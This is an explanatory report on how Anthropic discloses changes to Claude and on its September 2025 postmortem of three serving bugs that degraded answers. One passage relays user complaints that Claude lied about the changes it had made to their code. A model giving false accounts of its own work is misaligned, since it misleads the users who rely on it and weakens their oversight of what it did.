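# How Anthropic discloses changes in Claude's behavior, and its September 2025 postmortem on degraded quality

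## What can change in Claude, and what Anthropic publishes about it

Claude is a family of large language models made by Anthropic. The models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. People use Claude through chat apps on the web and on phones, through Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and through the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Several times since 2024, users have complained that Claude's answers had become worse. In August 2024, during one wave of complaints, Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its chat apps. These are standing instructions that it places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. In September 2025, after another wave, it published a postmortem, a report that explains what went wrong, why, and what will change. Anthropic blamed three bugs and denied that it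 lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

Outsiders cannot check that denial directly. How much they can rely on it depends partly on which changes to Claude they would normally hear about, and this varies between parts of the system.

### The layers of change

The model weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model itself. A user who moves to new weights may notice that Claude knows different things. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, still had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) found, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, that Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which came out that April with knowledge up to January 2026. Anthropic has promised to change a model's identifier,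 the name software uses to call it, after any update to the model, as Willison recorded in *Anthropic release notes* in June 2024.

The system prompt can change while the weights stay the same. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, got a new prompt in January 2026, three months after its release. Often both change at once. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026, it added a long passage to the prompt that forbids reproducing song lyrics, even a single chorus, unless the song dates from before 1929. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, doubted that the timing was a coincidence, since news had broken within days that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data. A user who was refused a chorus that week could not have told from the chat whether new weights or a new instruction caused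 the refusal, but the published prompt makes the instruction the most likely cause.

Claude's behavior also depends on product settings, which are separate from the model. The setting that most affects quality is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. More effort usually gives better answers but takes more time and tokens. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium, and users might have noticed shallower work. Memory is another setting. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for the apps, since August 2026 Claude has carried memories between ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and memory is on by default for individual plans.

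The serving infrastructure consists of the chips, compilers and routing software that run the model and return its answers. A fault there can make the model's answers worse even when its weights are fine. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that some users found odd characters or broken code in their answers in August and September 2025. One of the three bugs caused these errors.

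Anthropic also applies safeguards, which consist of classifiers (automatic filters that look for dangerous requests) and the measures they trigger. For example, someone who asks one of the Fable models about cybersecurity may get an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic explains this rerouting in Opus 5's system prompt so that the model can answer puzzled users, and estimates that it happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The English text appears in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of Anthropic's prompt page. Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not see, which Anthropic withdrew in June 2026.

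Some behavior is hard to assign to any layer, and a company can only log the changes it knows about. In May, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of people on Reddit had complained over a period of months that Claude told them to get some rest, and that nobody, apparently including Anthropic, fully understood why.

### How the prompt notes began

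Anthropic first disclosed a system prompt informally. In March 2024, days after the release of Claude 3, Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell posted the model's prompt on X and explained it in detail. In the short prompt, reprinted in The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots*, Anthropic told Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would, to keep replies to very simple questions concise, and to help people express widely held views even where it disagreed with them. Willison (2024), in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, praised the company for "proudly documenting" something that a provider might have kept hidden. The Decoder suggested that the "highly informed individual" line could be what made Claude 3 sound self-aware, but had no experiment to support this. Readers can easily attribute behavior to a published prompt when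 it may come from the model's weights.

Within weeks of Claude 3's launch, some users complained that it had gotten worse. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied in April 2024 that the model is a static file loaded onto tens of thousands of identical servers, and that "The model file never changes" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He added that Anthropic had not changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The quoted reply addresses the weights, the software and the temperature, but not the system prompt.

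In June 2024 Anthropic started general release notes for its API and its apps. Willison was pleased to see them but wanted notes on the models themselves. By late August users were complaining again, this time about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* described a popular Reddit post by a user who said they had canceled their subscription because Claude forgot tasks quickly and struggled with basic coding.

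On 26 August Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced on X a new section of the documentation that would log changes to the default system prompts of claude.ai and the mobile apps. In a longer statement of the same date, which Willison (2024) quoted, Albert gave the reason as "We've read and heard that you'd appreciate more transparency" about when changes happen, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior* said he gave none. Albert also acknowledged feedback that some users found Claude less helpful than usual. He reported that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues, and confirmed that Anthropic had made no changes to "the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline" (the pipeline is the system that runs the model).

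Complaints of worse answers very probably helped prompt the notes, though Albert did not quite say so. His statement mentions the wish for transparency and the complaints one after the other. It also appeared on the Reddit forum for Claude users, where a substantial part of the community was convinced that Sonnet had "degraded significantly in recent weeks", as Alex Bradbury put it in an online exchange with Willison and Adams. In the same exchange, Willison called the belief in weakening models a "superstition", a judgment that the bugs of 2025 would complicate. But Askell's thread and the June release notes show that Anthropic was already moving toward disclosure before these complaints. The published prompts also filled a gap in Albert's denial. He had vouched for the model and the pipeline but not for the prompt, and the prompts were dated 12 July, which implied that the default instructions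 had not changed for six weeks.

Those first prompts covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku's was only a few sentences long, and Sonnet's was the longest. Anthropic instructed Sonnet to respond "as if it is completely face blind" and never to name a person from a photograph. It also told Sonnet to think through math problems step by step before answering and not to begin a reply with "Certainly". Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, enjoyed instructions like this last one, which hint at an annoying habit the company was trying to correct, and welcomed the publication as an extension of the openness Askell had shown in March.

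Press coverage was also favorable, though some of it questioned Anthropic's motive. SiliconANGLE wrote that no AI provider had published its system prompts before. The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* recalled Askell's thread and noted that companies usually treat these prompts as trade secrets. TechCrunch described the release as part of Anthropic's "continued effort to paint itself as a more ethical, transparent AI vendor", a passage that Slashdot reproduced in *Anthropic Publishes the 'System Prompts' That Make Claude Tick*. Alastair Paterson of the security firm Harmonic made much the same point in ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*. Peter van der Putten of Leiden University told ITPro that the step was significant for AI ethics but warned against overestimating the importance of the system prompt. His warning still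 holds, because the prompt is only one of the layers at which Claude can change.

### What the notes cover and what they omit

The log has become a usable historical record. Its entries include dates and the prompt text, and Anthropic adds entries when it revises a prompt between model releases, as it did twice for Opus 4. The prompts have also grown a great deal. *Evolution of Claude System Prompts*, by jsynowiec, reports that the prompt for the small Haiku models went from one line in July 2024 to 145 lines that October.

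Anthropic publishes the wording of Claude's system prompts but seldom explains why it revises them. For Fable 5.1, it deleted a paragraph barring Claude from fostering reliance on itself or asking people to keep talking. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, the technology writer Drew Breunig (2026) could only guess that, at best, the old rule had made conversations end too abruptly and, at worst, it had reduced usage.

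Anthropic has limited the notes to its apps from the first day. The API does not use these prompts, so developers whose API results change will find no explanation in the notes. According to the current index page, Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, "used in some chats with web search turned off", and other chats use unpublished versions. The older single-page archive, Anthropic's *System Prompts*, did not mention this in spring 2026, when Opus 4.7 was its newest entry, although some chats had by then used unpublished versions for at least a year.

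In May 2025, Willison compared the official prompt with a leaked full copy in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* and concluded that the official one was "not the full story". It omitted the descriptions of Claude's tools, including 6,471 tokens of instructions for web search. Those instructions governed behavior that users can see, such as how many searches Claude runs for a complex question and how long a passage it may quote from a web page. They also banned reproducing song lyrics in any form. Anyone who relied on the official log would have dated that rule to September 2026, although a version of it had applied to chats with search turned on more than a year earlier.

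The same thing happened with Fable. Breunig compared the extracted prompts of Fable 5 and 5.1 and found that Anthropic had rewritten the search rules. The old rules prescribed one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. Under the new ones, Claude is to use as many calls as it needs to answer well, and no more. Anthropic had also changed which financial details in Claude's memory count as sensitive, so that a salary does and a monthly rent payment does not. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of the page, gives the official Fable 5 prompt in English, and the original versions of both passages are missing from it. Extracted prompts are unofficial, and a model can garble its own instructions, but the passage on lists and bullet points that Breunig quotes from Fable 5 matches Anthropic's text word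 for word.

Willison has tested the gap by asking the model. In April 2026 Claude listed 23 tools, whose descriptions Anthropic does not publish. In September Willison noticed that the official Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentioned the tool Claude can use to end an abusive conversation. Fable 5.1 still gave detailed rules for using it, and attributed them to blocks of text that follow the core prompt and depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic's notice about unpublished versions makes this one credible.

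Anthropic also inserts text in the middle of conversations. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic names six reminders that it may send when a classifier fires or another condition is met. It adds the one for long conversations to the end of the user's message. The names are public, but the prompt does not include the wording. Some users seem to notice the effect. *The Long Conversation Problem*, an opinion piece in UX Magazine, quotes someone whose long chats kept turning into discussions of how annoying the reminders were.

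For Claude Code and Cowork, as Willison regretted in September 2026, Anthropic publishes no system prompts at all.

### Where a change would appear

Anthropic keeps separate change logs for different products. Its *Claude Platform release notes* list changes to the API, the developer kits and the Console, and direct readers to the release notes for the apps and a changelog for Claude Code. A status page reports outages and other incidents. With a new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document on tests and safeguards, which it sometimes corrects later. The card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) includes a dated list of corrections, one of which concerns remarks about an earlier version of the safeguards. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, covers the fallback to another model. Anthropic also publishes postmortems on some failures, at its discretion.

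| Layer | Where Anthropic would disclose a change | No regular place of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | New model identifier, release notes, system card | |
| System prompt | Prompt notes, for one core version in the chat apps | Tool, search and memory instructions; prompts of Claude Code and Cowork |
| Product settings | Release notes for the apps, changelog for Claude Code | |
| Serving infrastructure | Status page for incidents, postmortem after some failures | Routine changes |
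| Safeguards | System card, product pages | Wording of reminders in mid-conversation |

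## The three bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic disclosed the problems in stages over almost three weeks. The first notice, on 29 August 2025, concerned Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of the notice on an outage-tracking site, says that some requests to Opus 4.1 got worse answers from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) puts the length at 56.5 hours. Users might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code". Tool calling is the model's use of other programs, for example to edit a file. Anthropic blamed a rollout of its serving software, which it had reversed for Opus 4.1 and was still reversing for Opus 4.

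On 9 September Anthropic described two more bugs on its status page and said it had fixed both. According to *Model output quality* (2025), one bug had worsened answers to a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a larger impact from 29 August. The other had affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic denied that it ever degrades quality intentionally, and said it was still monitoring complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it announced that the bug affecting Haiku 3.5 had also affected Opus 3. Ten minutes later it wrote that it had found the root causes, had deployed a mitigation for each and saw no ongoing issues.

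Anthropic published the full account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), on 17 September. The three bugs overlapped in time. One of them corrupted the output, and its dates match the notice of 29 August.

| Bug | Model | Dates on Anthropic's own services | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
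| Output corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | Not published |
| Output corruption | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Top-k bug | Haiku 3.5 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back 4 September | Not published |
| Top-k bug | Opus 3 (probable) | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back 12 September | Not published |
| Top-k bug | Sonnet 4 (possible) | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back as a precaution | Not published |

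Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, and Anthropic says it aims to give users the same quality whichever chip handles their request. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own services or through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Two of the three bugs arose in software for the TPUs and did not reach the cloud platforms.

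### The routing error

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens, and had set up separate servers for it. From 5 August, some requests with short contexts went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers.

At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests across servers (load balancing), which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour of 31 August, the problem affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

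Anthropic did not explain why a server for long contexts would do worse on short ones. Some open models handle longer texts by stretching the way they encode a token's position, which can make them slightly worse at short texts. Sonnet 4 may have had the same weakness, but this is a guess.

The misrouting affected some users far more than others. On Bedrock, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, counted from 12 August. On Google's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004% between 27 August and 16 September. But about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A company using Claude through Vertex AI could therefore have noticed nothing wrong while many Claude Code subscribers were having problems.

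Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. A small calculation shows how much this matters, using an invented session length and only one figure from Anthropic, the 0.8%.

In 1,000 sessions of 20 messages each, a misrouting rate of 0.8% sends 160 of the 20,000 messages to the wrong server. If each message is routed independently, the chance that a session has no misrouted messages is 0.992 to the 20th power, or about 85%. About 15% of sessions therefore contain a misrouted message, usually just one. If routing is fully sticky, the 160 misrouted messages make up eight entire sessions, or 0.8% of the total.

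At the peak rate of 16%, routing each request independently would misroute at least one request in about 97% of such sessions, while fully sticky routing would misroute every request in 16% of them.

The real system was somewhere in between, since Anthropic said only that follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to what an affected person experienced. The 30% figure has a similar limit because a programmer with one bad message and a programmer with a hundred each count once. Anthropic did not publish how the bad messages were distributed among users.

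Anthropic deployed corrected routing logic on 4 September. It completed the rollout on its own platforms and on Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September. The Bedrock date is one day after the postmortem came out, so Anthropic either predicted it or edited the text later. Anthropic had called the routing bug resolved on its status page on 9 September, though by the postmortem's dates the rollout may have continued for another week.

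### Output corruption

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. Afterwards, an optimization meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters, such as the Thai word for hello, in the middle of the answer. Others got code with obvious syntax errors.

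A configuration error can make a model write Thai because the serving software does the arithmetic that turns the weights into a probability for each possible next token. An error in that arithmetic can produce a stray token, which then becomes part of the input for the rest of the response.

Anthropic identified the problem and rolled the change back on 2 September. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test should catch a Thai greeting in an English answer, but it may not catch a wrong token that happens to be an English word.

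According to the postmortem, the corruption of both Opus models ended on 28 August, but in its 29 August notice, recorded by IsDown, Anthropic was still "in the process of rolling it back" for Opus 4. Some Opus 4 users may therefore have had bad answers for a day or so longer than the postmortem implies.

### The top-k bug

This was the hardest bug to find, and Anthropic explained it in the most detail. It was in the step that picks the next token.

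A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic uses top-p sampling to avoid drawing very unlikely tokens, which can produce nonsense. The software ranks the tokens from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. It discards the rest, rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept so that they add up to 1, and draws from those.

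Suppose a sentence begins "The sky is", and the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.60, "clear" 0.25, "grey" 0.10 and "falling" 0.05. (The numbers are invented.) With a threshold of 0.99, all four words stay on the list, because the first three add up to only 0.95. If a bug drops "blue" from the list, the other three add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives 0.625 for "clear", 0.25 for "grey" and 0.125 for "falling". The sentence will still be grammatical, but the model's preferred word can't appear, and "falling", the strangest option, is two and a half times as likely as before.

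Dropping the most probable token does the most damage when its probability is highest. In a line of code, the correct next token might have a probability of 0.98 and two wrong ones 0.01 each. If the software drops the correct token, it picks one of the two wrong ones with equal probability.

#### The clash between 16 and 32 bits

Anthropic had found a milder form of this failure in December 2024. Its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, the setting at which the software should always choose that token. Anthropic deployed a workaround for that case.

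A mismatch in numerical precision caused the bug. Claude's next-token probabilities are computed in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector processors work natively with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. To save time, Google's compiler for these chips, XLA, converts some operations to 32 bits, which a default setting allows. Operations that had to agree on the most likely token therefore ran at different precision and sometimes disagreed. When they did, that token could be dropped from consideration.

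For example, two tokens might have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. A 32-bit format keeps them distinct, but bf16 rounds both to about 0.4004. If one step finds the maximum in 32 bits, 0.4012, and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 value reaches that maximum, it drops both.

In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers traced the December problem to this mismatch, and found that the compiler was behaving as intended under its default setting. On 26 August they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the precision problem and improved the handling of tokens near the top-p threshold. (Anthropic's summary of the bug dates the deployment to 25 August, but its detailed account and the status page both give the 26th.) Because they believed they had fixed the root cause, they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second, worse bug.

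#### The approximate search

To apply the cutoff, the software must first find the most likely tokens. This is slow because the model is too large for one chip. Anthropic splits it across dozens of chips, so ranking the tokens requires coordinating data between them. To save time, the software used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds roughly the k largest numbers in a list without sorting all of it.

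Chern, Hechtman and colleagues designed the algorithm at Google for searching large databases and described it in *TPU-KNN* (2022). It divides the list into bins and keeps only the largest number in each bin. An optional second step sorts this shorter list exactly. The method makes a mistake when two of the k largest numbers land in the same bin, because it keeps only one of them. With L bins, it finds on average at least ((L − 1)/L)^(k − 1) of the true top k. To find 95% of the top 50, for example, it needs about 980 bins. The documentation of JAX, the Google software library that offers the operation, gives 95% as the default target.

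This is normally a good trade-off for a language model, because a correct version always keeps the largest number, which is the largest in whichever bin it lands in. The formula gives the same result, since with k = 1 the exponent is zero and the expected share is 100%. The method may lose a token further down the ranking, which Anthropic had accepted because such tokens rarely affect quality.

The compiled version on the TPUs returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together) and model configurations, and could lose the most likely token. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which suggests that the fault lay in the compiler rather than the algorithm.

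The failures also came and went depending on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Bjarke Roune, who led the software work on an earlier generation of TPUs at Google, considers such intermittent correctness bugs the worst kind, because the system seems to be working and tests can easily miss them. Chern and colleagues had presented the operation as available in JAX in 2022, though Roune described it as new to XLA and evidently under-tested.

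#### Reach and repair

Anthropic first noticed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. It then found user reports about Opus 3 that matched the bug, and rolled that model back on 12 September. By then, Opus 3 had probably had the bug for more than two weeks.

The evidence for Sonnet 4 is weaker. On 9 September Anthropic said that the bug affected some Sonnet 4 requests, but in the postmortem it wrote only that some may have been affected. It reported that it could not reproduce the bug on that model despite extensive investigation, though it still rolled Sonnet 4 back.

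For a lasting fix, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with exact top-k, which its engineers had found during the investigation was no longer prohibitively slow. They also moved some further operations to 32-bit precision. The new version is slightly less efficient, which Anthropic accepted because "Model quality is non-negotiable". The company also worked with Google's XLA team on a fix for the compiler. In rare cases, developers who had tuned their own top-p setting might need to adjust it again, because the corrected software could treat tokens near the threshold slightly differently.

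### Why the bugs took weeks to find

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and deploy a change to a small "canary" group first. These checks missed the degradation users were reporting. Anthropic called this a critical gap and admitted it should have identified the problems earlier. It had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so it can still complete a task after producing a bad token.

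A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how little misrouting might change a benchmark score. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and Claude normally passes 70% of them but only 50% when requests are misrouted. Chance alone moves the score by about two percentage points between runs. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 0.16 points, which is too little to notice. At 16%, it falls by 3.2 points, which an engineer could still attribute to chance. These figures assume that test requests are routed in the same way as customers' requests. If they go straight to a correctly configured server, the score does not fall at all.

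Users saw the failures in their own work, but Anthropic's privacy and security rules limit how and when staff can read conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but in this case they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so users' reports looked like random, inconsistent degradation. In the last days of August, one Sonnet 4 user might get Thai characters in a response, another might get a poor answer from a long-context server, and a third might notice nothing.

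Anthropic also had no clear way to connect online complaints with its recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately link them to the load-balancing change it had made that day, because the change was standard. This may be the most telling of the reasons, since the timing was a strong clue that Anthropic could have noticed without access to private conversations, by regularly comparing the volume of complaints with a log of deployments.

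### What Anthropic promised to change

Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably tell a working implementation from a broken one, and would keep improving them. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real customers. That change is most relevant to the routing error, which a test on a separate, correctly configured server would miss. Anthropic also said it would build better tools for investigating user reports without weakening users' privacy, and would reuse some of the tools its engineers had made during the incident.

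These promises came without deadlines, and Anthropic did not undertake to publish the results of the new evaluations.

Anthropic also asked users to keep sending feedback, since user reports had led it to the problem with Opus 3. Users could send it with the /bug command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in the apps. Anthropic invited developers and researchers to send in their own methods for measuring quality.

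## What users suspected, and how outsiders judged the explanation

The strongest form of the suspicion was that Anthropic had sold more use of Claude than its computers could supply, and was serving a cheaper or weaker version at busy times to cover the shortfall. A provider can do this without changing the price or the model's name. One method is quantization, which stores the model's weights as less precise numbers so that each answer takes less memory and computing power. The text stays fluent, and a user can't tell from one bad answer whether the model was weakened or the answer was just bad luck.

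Anthropic had an obvious motive for what users suspected. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so heavy use raises the company's costs but not its revenue. In a notice of 28 July 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

### Why throttling seemed plausible

Computing capacity was short that summer. In mid-July, subscribers to the $200 Max plan began to hit their usage limits much sooner than before, in a week with more than half a dozen service disruptions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Claude users experienced unannounced usage limit reductions* (2025). Anthropic had not announced any change. The Decoder's *Anthropic appears to tighten the usage limits for Claude code* pointed out that the limits already shifted with server load. Since Anthropic varied how much people could use Claude according to demand, users could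 easily suppose that it varied the quality too.

The July notice announced weekly limits starting on 28 August. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul*, Anthropic cited "unprecedented demand" for Claude Code and told subscribers that people who ran Claude around the clock were "impacting system capacity for all". Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, later acknowledged "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one customer counted 50 incidents on Anthropic's status page in July and 40 in August.

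Most of the complaints were about programming. One Reddit user wrote that Claude had become "significantly dumber" and "ignored its own plan". Others wrote that it lied about the changes it had made to their code. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* collected these reports and added that the outlet's own developers had noticed problems. Some users blamed deliberate throttling, and others blamed quantization. Skeptics blamed the users' growing codebases or "context rot", the tendency of a model to do worse as a conversation gets longer.

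When Anthropic admitted two bugs on 9 September, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025) was sure that the company had degraded the model "100% on purpose", because it had run out of capacity or was losing money too fast. Another suspected that an attempt to save money had accidentally made the model worse. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them. If the provider loosens the check, answers come faster but become more like what the small model would have written. The commenter guessed that Anthropic had set the check too loosely. This was the wrong mechanism, but it was closer to the eventual explanation than the theory of deliberate degradation.

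### Reactions to the postmortem

Willison was "really glad" that Anthropic had published so much detail, but thought its reputation for serving models reliably had "taken a notable hit". InfoQ quoted two sympathetic engineers at rival companies. Clive Chan of OpenAI wrote "great job to everyone who worked on the debug and writeup", and Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of chip was worth the effect on customers.

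Mike Hearn, a commenter whom InfoQ also quoted, was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic checks on single pieces of code. Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, and the company's remedy was to rely more on evaluations of the whole model. The criticism is fair, though a unit test might well have missed this bug because it appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations.

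Tim Kellogg, who blogs about AI, appreciated the details but called them "the minimum level of transparency" and said "we're owed more than this". The harshest criticism came before the postmortem, in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late*, a developer's response to the 9 September notice on the blog I Like Kill Nerds. The developer demanded a postmortem with exact causes and times, refunds, a public dashboard of coding scores, and engineers who would answer questions on Reddit. Anthropic met most of the first demand about a week later, but offered no refunds or dashboard.

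The Decoder concluded that the postmortem "confirms that users were right". It confirms that quality had dropped, but not the throttling theory.

The damage to Anthropic's reputation may not have lasted. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzed 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems from October 2022 to December 2025. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the share of negative posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27%, while negative posts about OpenAI's and Google's became more common. These figures measure mood, though, and a two-year trend can hide a month in which mood worsened.

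### Intent

The three bugs explain the wave of late August well and some other complaints badly or not at all.

| What users reported | Bug that could explain it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign characters and broken code in late August | Output corruption | Very little |
| Whole sessions of poor work from 29 August | Routing error, made worse by sticky routing | How many users had long runs of bad answers |
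| Worse answers in early August | Routing error | It affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at that stage |
| Poor work from Opus 4.1, still under investigation on 9 September | Output corruption, for 25 to 28 August | Anthropic named no cause for later dates |
| A drop around noon Eastern time, still noticeable in mid-September | None with a known daily pattern | Whether the drop was real, since it rests on one person's impression |

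Anthropic wrote in the postmortem that infrastructure bugs "alone" caused the problems users reported, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Some of the complaints probably had ordinary causes, such as long conversations, and others may have had causes that nobody found.

The bugs look like accidents. Putting Thai words into English answers saves no money, and a company trying to cut costs would be unlikely to start with Haiku 3.5, one of its smaller models. The repair also made the software slightly less efficient. On Hacker News, one user still found it unbelievable that Anthropic could have missed the drop in quality for weeks, and said the story "does not pass the sniff test". Another asked for proof and was only referred to the complaints on Reddit, which show that quality fell but don't establish the cause.

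Still, the pursuit of speed played a part, since both the output corruption and the compiler bug arose in optimizations meant to save time. In its August notice, which IsDown copied, Anthropic said it often makes changes to improve "efficiency and throughput" and always intends to keep the same quality. Willison found this compatible with Anthropic's promise about unchanged weights, provided the changes do not affect the answers, but added that Anthropic had clearly failed to meet that condition recently. Users who suspected that Anthropic was changing how it served Claude to save money were partly right, but they had no evidence that it knowingly accepted worse answers.

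The routing error may have accidentally sent some users' requests to a different model. Kellogg presumed that the servers for long contexts ran a differently trained model, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

Quality could also have varied with demand without anyone intending it. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch size can depend on traffic. Haiku 3.5 users might therefore have gotten worse answers at busy hours, as the throttling theory predicts, though Anthropic has reported no such pattern.

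### Extent

On 9 September Anthropic wrote that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. In its postmortem eight days later, it reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

The Hacker News user extr, who used Claude Code through Vertex AI and had noticed nothing wrong, thought the bugs were "substantially less prevalent" than online reports suggested. The user argued that most of the trouble fell within a week or two and that a single bad message is "basically nothing". Others replied that 30% of users is a lot and pointed to the sticky routing.

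The two figures are compatible, because people who use Claude Code send many messages. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 of them has about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. "A small percentage" was probably accurate for requests over the whole month, but it gave a poor idea of how many people were affected. Even extr wanted Anthropic to publish the full distribution, which would have settled the argument. Another commenter noticed that the company gave no rate for the compiler bug.

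### Timing

Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that the first complaints came in early August and were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback. It said it began to investigate in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The first public notice, on 29 August, came 24 days after the routing error began and covered only the Opus models. Sonnet 4 users got no notice until 9 September, 35 days after the error began.

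Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for its silence in the first weeks. Complaints about worse answers are common, and Willison wrote on 30 August that they often turn out to be unfounded. That excuse no longer applied by 4 September, when Anthropic deployed the routing fix and so knew that at least some of the complaints were justified. It took another five days to tell users.

I Like Kill Nerds noted that the notice appeared only after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had shared a screenshot of an unhappy Claude forum. His post may have hastened the notice, but it is unlikely to have caused the fix, which Anthropic had begun to deploy days earlier.

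### Remedy

Neither the status notices nor the postmortem offered credits or refunds. One of the first commenters on the 9 September notice asked whether Anthropic would credit affected accounts. After the postmortem, a subscriber complained that a $200 plan had at times felt less useful than ChatGPT's $20 one. Another user replied that Anthropic's terms almost certainly don't guarantee any particular quality of answer, even on paid plans.

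That may settle what the company owed legally, but not whether it treated its customers well. Anthropic published the share of Claude Code users who had messages misrouted, so it could evidently count them, and it could presumably have credited at least those with the most misrouted messages. In April 2026, after different problems with Claude Code, it reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

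### Whether an outsider could check the denial

Researchers have studied the related problem of telling whether a provider is secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it sells. Will Cai and colleagues explain why this is hard in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). The customer sees only the output, and a dishonest provider can recognize test questions and answer those with the real model, or mix real and substitute answers at random.

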